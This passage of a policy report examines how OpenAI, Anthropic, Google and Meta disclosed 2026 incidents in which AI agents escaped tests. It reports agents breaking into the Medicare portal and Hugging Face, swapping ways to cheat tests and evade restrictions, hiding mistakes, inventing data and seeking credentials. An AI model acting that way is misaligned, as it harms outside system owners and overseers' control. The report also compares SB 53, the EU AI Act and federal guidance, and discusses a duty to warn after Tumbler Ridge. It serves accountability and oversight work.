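OpenAI has given a different explanation for each case. For the Medicare portal, it said it wanted to finish its internal investigation before telling the government. There is a decent argument for waiting, since a hasty report can be wrong. It would also have caused alarm to report that an AI agent had entered a health system without being able to say whether it had seen anyone's medical records. OpenAI needed time to check this before it could at least reassure readers of the 10 September email about patients' records.

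Services Australia held the site's logs and could have helped to establish which data the agent had reached. It was also the only party able to fix the weakness in the site. On 12 August, OpenAI could have sent it a short message describing the weakness, explaining that the data check was still under way, and promising an update within a few days. A company can investigate and notify at the same time, so the need for a careful investigation is a much better reason to delay publishing conclusions than to delay warning the victim.

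In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI conceded that it "should have handled our response better". Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Albanese replied that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public. OpenAI's chief strategy officer again expressed regret at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

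OpenAI explained that it had regarded the wiki incident as research. It handled the Hugging Face incident with the standard procedure for a security breach, but saw the wiki incident as one more example of misalignment, similar to those it had already shared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

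The distinction has some merit. Nobody reported stolen data or lasting damage on the wiki, and most safety research describes a model's general tendencies rather than particular events. Researchers reasonably wait until they understand a finding before they publish it. But an experiment that stays inside a laboratory has no victims, whereas these agents were writing on somebody else's website. From then on, people outside the company had a claim to an explanation.

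Stan objects that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld specific incidents. For example, the company disclosed that its new Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight, but did not disclose that agents had spent weeks on a public site exchanging ways to get around its restrictions. A reader who knows only the category can't tell whether the behaviour appeared only in a contrived test or had already affected strangers. OpenAI conceded much of this point in its statement of 5 September, which called for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

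Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. In both cases, agents set up a shared message board and used it to swap ways of cheating on a test. But her claim requires that OpenAI understood the posts in June, and that publication would have led it to tighten its tests within about two weeks. If staff knew and changed nothing, it isn't obvious that a public report would have made them act so quickly. Disclosure would at least have let outsiders press for changes and given other websites a reason to look for similar posts.

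### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin describe how it works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment.
2. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI publishes a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a "minor investigation" within twelve. A "larger investigation" takes longer. This slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.
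4. OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation is complete. Security, legal duties and the need to let others make repairs can all delay the details.
5. An employee who thinks a case should be public, but whom the reviewers overrule, can take it to senior leadership.

The framework favours publication even when an incident's importance is unclear. That is a sensible default for misalignment, because slightly odd behaviour in one model can be an early sign of a more serious problem in the next.

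The six reports describe models that hid their mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or put files on the public internet. In one case, models passed answers between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. If both are right, more than four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed it.

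### Would it have made a difference?

If an employee had flagged the wiki posts on 22 June and the reviewers had assigned the case to a track immediately, the six-business-day deadline would have fallen on 30 June, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face. The twelve-business-day deadline would have fallen on 8 or 9 July, just as the attack began, depending on whether OpenAI counts the Independence Day holiday as a business day. If OpenAI instead learned of the posts on 14 August, the deadlines would have been 24 August and 1 September. In either case, OpenAI would have told the public before Reuters did.

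The wiki belonged to a third party. If the reviewers had considered the case complex for that reason, it would have gone onto the slow track, which has no fixed number of days in Fried and Sabin's account. The cases that affect outsiders most are therefore the most likely to have no fixed deadline.

The problem is clearer in the Medicare case. Counting from 12 August, the deadlines would have been 20 and 28 August. A government website with an unfixed vulnerability clearly belongs under the later deadline, because publishing the details on 20 August would have put the site at greater risk. Services Australia needed to be told privately, but the deadlines that Fried and Sabin report are all for telling the public. A separate deadline for telling the affected system's owner, perhaps a day or two after OpenAI first suspects an intrusion, would have helped Australia more than either existing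 deadline.

On 16 September, OpenAI made six incidents public but left out the Medicare break-in, which it already knew about. Withholding the details was defensible because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the break-in before they were ready. The thirteen days between the email and Albanese's announcement were therefore partly the government's choice, and they are the easiest part of the delay to justify.

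No version of the framework shortens the time it takes to detect an incident, which begins before any employee has something to flag. It would not have shortened the first 55 days of the Medicare case.

### Who decides what counts?

Critics mainly object that OpenAI's own staff decide whether an event is misalignment, which track it belongs on and whether a legal or security reason justifies delaying disclosure. An employee who disagrees can appeal only to the company's leaders. Employees told Reuters that executives urged silence in the wiki case, so an appeal would have gone to the people with the strongest reason to refuse it. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

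Several critics don't want disclosure left to the companies. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that American transparency laws don't cover events like the wiki posts and that legislators should extend them. Mowshowitz also wants disclosure of rogue AI activity to be compulsory. The Next Web reports that Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce said AI should meet the standards society applies to other high-risk scientific research.

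OpenAI doesn't claim that its procedure is enough. Chen said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed, and OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. A voluntary procedure is better than none because it gives staff an official route for raising a case and commits the company to deadlines, so others can see if it misses them.

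However, outsiders can tell whether a company missed a deadline only if they know when the disclosure period began. If every report gave the date of the event, the date an employee flagged it and the date of the decision, readers could check the cases that OpenAI chose to publish. To check the cases it rejected, someone outside the company would have to see the full list of flags. With that list, an outsider in August could have asked why the wiki posts were missing from a technical report about agents that behaved in much the same way.

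### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In the public cases, Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI to volunteer its failures. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but did not try to hide what they had done. Fischer and Presta call the report comprehensive. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests.

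On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. In another case involving a real government system, Claude sent visa forms to the State Department. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

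The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Because the two months cover both detection and reporting, they don't show whether Anthropic was slow to notice the tip or slow to tell the police. The police waited somewhat less time than Services Australia did. The delay was harmless only because the tip ended up as spam; false information about a murder could have led detectives to pursue an innocent person within days.

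Google did worse on the one measure available. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Because another organisation ran the test, Google may have had to rely on it for the logs and for news of the hacks. That could explain a slow start, but not why Google made no public statement until a newspaper asked. For the three companies, whether they were told earlier matters more than when the article appeared.

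Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). By then, three developers had acknowledged break-ins during tests, and Google became the fourth in September. Anthropic's list of incidents is the longest after OpenAI's, though that may only be because it searched more thoroughly.

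## Which incidents must be reported by law?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law that requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether the company had to.

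### What each law counts as an incident

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires reports of any "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
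- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

The second event is rare, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois adopted the same four events almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither law applies until January 2027.

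The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report these incidents and possible remedies.

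Some older American laws not written for AI can also apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident if they determine that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain types of personal information.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can the public see it? |
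|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No, only anonymised yearly totals |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No, only anonymised yearly totals |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours from reasonable belief | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | No, only anonymised yearly totals |
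| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not as a rule |
| US securities rules | Four business days from finding the incident material | Investors | Yes |
| State data-breach laws | Varies | The people affected, and in some cases regulators | Varies |

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. These run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

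| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The shortest deadlines are for events that can spread quickly between organisations, where a few days' warning can prevent further damage.

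### Gaps in the deadlines

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The company must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But this rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has happened. Suppose an agent is loose in a hospital's network and could soon disable the ventilators, but has not yet hurt anyone. As worded, the laws would require a warning within 24 hours only if the agent had also deceived its developer. A responsible company would warn the hospital anyway, but the law should not rely on companies choosing to do so.

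The laws also differ in when the reporting period begins. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company might argue that it had found only odd log entries and was still working out what they meant. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because their 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the period starts only after the company notices something, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report.

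A legal deadline could have led to an earlier report of the Medicare break-in. OpenAI had documented the case by 12 August and told Services Australia on 10 September. Had these laws applied, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's on 27 August, two weeks before Services Australia was told.

That report would have gone to California's officials, however, and SB 53 does not require a developer to notify the owner of a system its model has entered. The officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. Illinois has a similar list. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's, but the office is not required to share them. Only the data-breach laws give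 victims a right to hear directly from a company, and they cover exposed personal information rather than a weakness in a website.

### Testing the Hugging Face break-in against each definition

OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe event of its kind that its models had caused, so it is a fair test of whether these definitions cover the incidents people worry about. The table groups the three state laws because their definitions match, and also includes the definition from federal guidance issued in October.

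| Definition | Does it cover the break-in? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: unauthorised access to model weights | No | There are no reports of injuries |
| State laws: harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No reported harm comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| State laws: loss of control | No | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of injuries |
| State laws: deceiving the developer | Arguable | The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but perhaps not by deception |
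| EU AI Act: serious incident | Disputed | It is unclear whether the Act covers models in internal tests, and how serious the harm must be |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the Act applies | The agents attacked another company's systems |
| US securities rules | Only in some cases | The company must be public and consider the incident material to its investors |
| State data-breach laws | Depends on the data | The agents reached some private data, but the laws protect only certain types |
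| Federal guidance: control incident | Yes | The agents left the test without instruction, but the guidance is voluntary |

The securities rules and data-breach laws fit Hugging Face's position better than OpenAI's. A company that suffers a break-in has to consider its investors and the people whose data it holds. But these laws may require nothing from a company whose model broke into someone else's systems, because that company may have lost no data and suffered no damage, even though it knows the most about the cause.

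### Why California's threshold was not met

The first three kinds of critical safety incident don't apply because each requires harm that did not occur. The only plausible argument for reporting rests on the fourth, deception, which requires no injury. Merken and Scarcella report that the agents bypassed OpenAI's internal controls and reached the open internet. But bypassing a control isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. A burglar who climbs through an open window deceives no one, unlike one who poses as a gas inspector to get in. If the agents simply found a weakness in the test's network, they probably didn't deceive anyone either.

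OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests, because the exception covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and this was a test of hacking skill. But even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the episode would count only if it demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that agents which reached a small amount of data are a long way from killing 50 people, or that agents able to leave a test and break into a real company have shown the abilities that a catastrophe would require. The statute doesn't specify how to settle this, and the developer makes the first judgement.

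The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition with an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly. The amendment kept trivial events out of the system, but it also removed many early warnings. According to SB 53's findings, timely reports should alert the authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks", which reports can't do very well if they are required only after harm occurs.

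Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader law, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53. Pho reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description better. SB 1047 would therefore have made a report more likely, though OpenAI could still have argued that the risk of a critical harm had not demonstrably increased.

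The narrow definition could also limit what the public learns. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If companies report only what the law requires, the first summary could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known incident of the year. SB 53 provides for an annual review of several definitions, such as which models count as frontier models, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". New York's and Illinois's annual reports, by contrast, must include any recommended changes to their laws.

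### Why lawyers disagree about the EU Act

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act applies to models that a company has not released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business news site, sets out the case that it may not:

1. The Act's duties fall on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market.
2. Its definition of such a model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.
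3. A model that exists only inside a company's tests may therefore fall outside the definition, however capable it is.
4. If so, the company has no duty to report what the model does there.

This argument has a sensible purpose, since legislators did not want to regulate every laboratory experiment. But it fits poorly with Article 55 of the Act, which also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. That requirement would make little sense if the duties began only at release. The case for the exclusion is also weaker once an experiment affects outsiders, as it did when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, which was equally exposed whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model.

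Whether a company must report an incident may depend on whether the model it was testing had been released. A company can't easily claim that a model it already sells in Europe has not reached the market. If the model is unreleased, the exclusion for models not yet on the market becomes a serious defence. Two identical break-ins could then have different legal consequences, even though the model's release made no difference to the victim.

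Whether the event was serious is a separate dispute. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and there are no reports that critical infrastructure failed. A lawyer would have to argue that the event was serious under the Act itself because it seriously harmed property or breached rules protecting fundamental rights, perhaps because of the private data. The code of practice makes the argument easier by listing cyberattacks, but a company can reply that a voluntary code can't widen the legal duty.

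Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported, but that future incidents may not have to be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that even this break-in had to be reported. Hennis writes for a firm that sells training on the Act, so his view carries less weight than a court's or the Commission's would, but neither the courts nor the Commission have settled the question.

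In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems after a public software library, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a consistent rule when it reported one incident and not the other.

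### The AI Office asks for information

The AI Office acted before lawyers had agreed, and at the end of August the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first requests for information since gaining enforcement powers that month. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and focused on systemic risk.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described requests that the EU AI Office had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered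 were insufficient.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Both companies had already disclosed these incidents publicly, but the regulator needed details they had not chosen to share. Its requests don't establish that either company broke the law. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed the Commission's questioning of the two companies among the main developments.

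American regulators have a weaker position. Merken and Scarcella found in September that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. A company that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if it finds no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

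The US government began to fill this gap in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent visa forms to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

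In response, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government.

The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA helps defend civilian ones. The federal guidance contains ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include preparing technical controls, monitoring, collecting evidence and verifying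 that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The last three are about reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" (SI is the government's abbreviation for super intelligence) for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Those limits may define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of it, and they can be implicit. For example, an agent assigned to research medical spending has no permission to break into a government website, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

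This definition fits the incidents of 2026 much better than the state laws do, because it depends on what the agent did rather than on how many people it hurt. The Medicare and visa cases would probably both qualify. The posts on the German wiki might too, though OpenAI could dispute whether they were "significant". The definition deliberately leaves out misuse, such as a criminal telling an agent to attack a hospital or an outsider hijacking it with hidden instructions, because in those cases someone directed the agent. A reporting system built only on control incidents would miss some of the worst attacks.

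The task force used the word "must", but all ten practices in the guidance published a week later are voluntary, so the demand seems to rest on political pressure rather than law. That pressure may work on large companies that want government contracts or fear regulation, but outsiders have little to enforce if a company decides that its incident was not significant.

More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The future work it lists includes updating the agency's general cybersecurity guidelines, improving evidence collection, and dividing responsibility more clearly between a model's developers and its users.

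### Proposals to close the gap

Fischer and Presta observe that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their agents break out. The most complete plan for changing this comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses as well as incidents.
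2. Cover models in training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report candidly and early.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

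The first two address the gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed. California's law covers internal use but usually requires actual harm, and the EU Act may not cover an unreleased model. The fourth would have helped the volunteers who ran the German wiki, who could not tell from a user name whether the posts came from OpenAI. The fifth matters because OpenAI could not have found the Medicare break-in without old records to search. GovAI also notes that investigations of the Hugging Face break-in were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered.

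None of the seven items on GovAI's list is a duty to tell the victim. The federal guidance recommends telling victims but does not require it. Legislators who adopt GovAI's list should add this duty, because it is the most useful one to the owner of an insecure website and one of the easiest to meet, since a first warning can be a single email.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer, describes California's SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Incident reports can ease this dilemma by showing what goes wrong. The report concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it. One of the writers has since joined the state office that will receive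 the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, so the report's ideas may influence both the office and the company.

Members of Congress have also proposed a bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight (Merken and Scarcella). A separate Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. The first bill would do more for incident reporting, because a company can take reasonable precautions and still have an accident that others need to know about.

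In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also asked for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a reversal. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as had the Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet, arguing that Congress should set a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but said that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

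OpenAI's support for stronger rules may be sincere. A company can change its mind after an accident, and a binding rule would also stop its rivals from gaining an advantage by staying silent. But its support would be more convincing if it had fully answered the members of Congress who asked about similar cases. Its reply, sent nine days after Chen's article, left out the wiki posts.

### Too many reports, too early

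Broader definitions could flood regulators with trivial reports. If a company's agents carried out 50 million tasks a month and one task in 500,000 crossed a limit, a law that covered every crossing would generate 100 reports a month from this company alone. Most might describe an agent that opened a forbidden web page and stopped. A small state office could easily overlook three reports that involved a break-in at another organisation.

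The law should require different reports for different events. The three break-ins would need individual reports, while the company could summarise the other 97 in a monthly table listing their number, their types, and how it detected them. A rule that requires a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission would also be easier to apply than one about "materially increased catastrophic risk". Company staff and regulators would disagree less often about what happened, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe to decide whether a report was required.

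The burden on developers depends mostly on what the report must contain. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, which any company able to train a frontier model can afford to write. Keeping detailed records and paying for independent investigations would cost much more, which is a good reason to reserve investigations for serious cases. The cost could matter more to smaller firms, since all three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, not only those with more than $500 million in revenue.

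A report written within 72 hours may also be wrong. A company might blame its model for an attack that a human carried out, or underestimate how much data an agent accessed. The state laws let developers amend their reports, and the EU's code calls for a first report, updates and a final version. Early errors do less damage in a confidential report than in a press release. Treating the first version as an admission of fault would do more harm, because companies would then have their lawyers remove the useful details.

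### Conflicting state rules

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, so a company that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will also meet California's. It must send the report to several offices, but it can send much the same document to all of them. Companies that operate across the United States complain about having to follow different rules in each state, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a law firm's advice to employers, warns of a "patchwork of state-by-state compliance requirements". For incident reports, the problem is smaller than that phrase suggests, but the rules would conflict if one state adopted GovAI's broader definition and the others kept the current one.

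The three laws also allow a developer to follow a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting requirements. State officials must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. In California, a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks state law.

California could therefore give voluntary federal guidance legal force for companies that choose to follow it. The October guidance might qualify if its reporting practices are specific enough. It probably would not qualify in Illinois, which also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, because none of the ten practices is an audit.

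A federal law could override the state laws entirely, as the draft Senate bill would. Whether that helped the public would depend on how the law defined an incident. If Congress copied the four events in the state laws, companies would have one rule to follow, but an event like the Hugging Face break-in could still go unreported.

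## When a company sees its model being misused, whom should it warn?

The federal guidance of October 2026 does not cover misuse, and few crimes by one person would reach the state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that notices a user planning an attack therefore has to decide mostly for itself whom to tell.

The company could warn the person in danger, tell the police, or tell the public and other companies about a pattern of misuse. If a woman learns that her former partner has been planning to kill her, she can leave home. The police can search his flat if they receive a name, a place and enough evidence. Other companies may need to know how he got a chatbot to help him, but they don't need to know who he is.

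### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school, then took her own life. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, why the company had not told police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account before the shooting. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but made no referral because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the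 shooting, as the force confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first public statement did not specify what the user had written. Victims' families say OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police.

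OpenAI accepts that its staff considered a referral and rejected it, but it disagrees with the plaintiffs about who made the decision and why. The plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

More details of the conversations emerged in December. An amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate mass-shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). To judge the June decision fairly, one has to separate what reviewers could read then from anything the attacker wrote later. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

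Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns, and had seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A relative told *The Globe and Mail* that the guns were returned about a month before the shooting. If so, a referral in June 2025 would have reached the police well before they gave the guns back.

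### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now treat a case as a possible imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts.

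According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that it started before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in use before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked for such a check in March, telling OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the RCMP. A company that changes its threshold should recheck at least its most serious past cases without being asked.

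OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported. Canada's justice minister threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes had already urged the government to regulate chatbots through a revised online harms law.

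The families filed suit in California in April. By September there were 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, 2026), and the province then filed its own. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that any lawsuit belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

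On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to make the attacker's conversations public, rejecting its argument that a federal privacy law protected them. Advice on tactics and making weapons will stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had requested (Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

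### The Tarasoff case

American courts have faced a similar question about therapists. In August 1969, according to a lawsuit by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, a patient named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he would kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name Tarasoff, but she was readily identifiable. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

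In the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the judges held that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn. The decision depends on three elements:

- **A special relationship.** People normally have no legal duty to control someone else or to warn others about him. The court made an exception for therapists because of their relationship with the patient, even if they have none with the victim.
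- **An identifiable victim.** The duty was to protect the foreseeable victim, and the therapists could have worked out who she was.
- **Professional judgement.** A therapist must show the skill and care that is ordinary in the profession. A wrong prediction, judged with hindsight, isn't enough to prove negligence.

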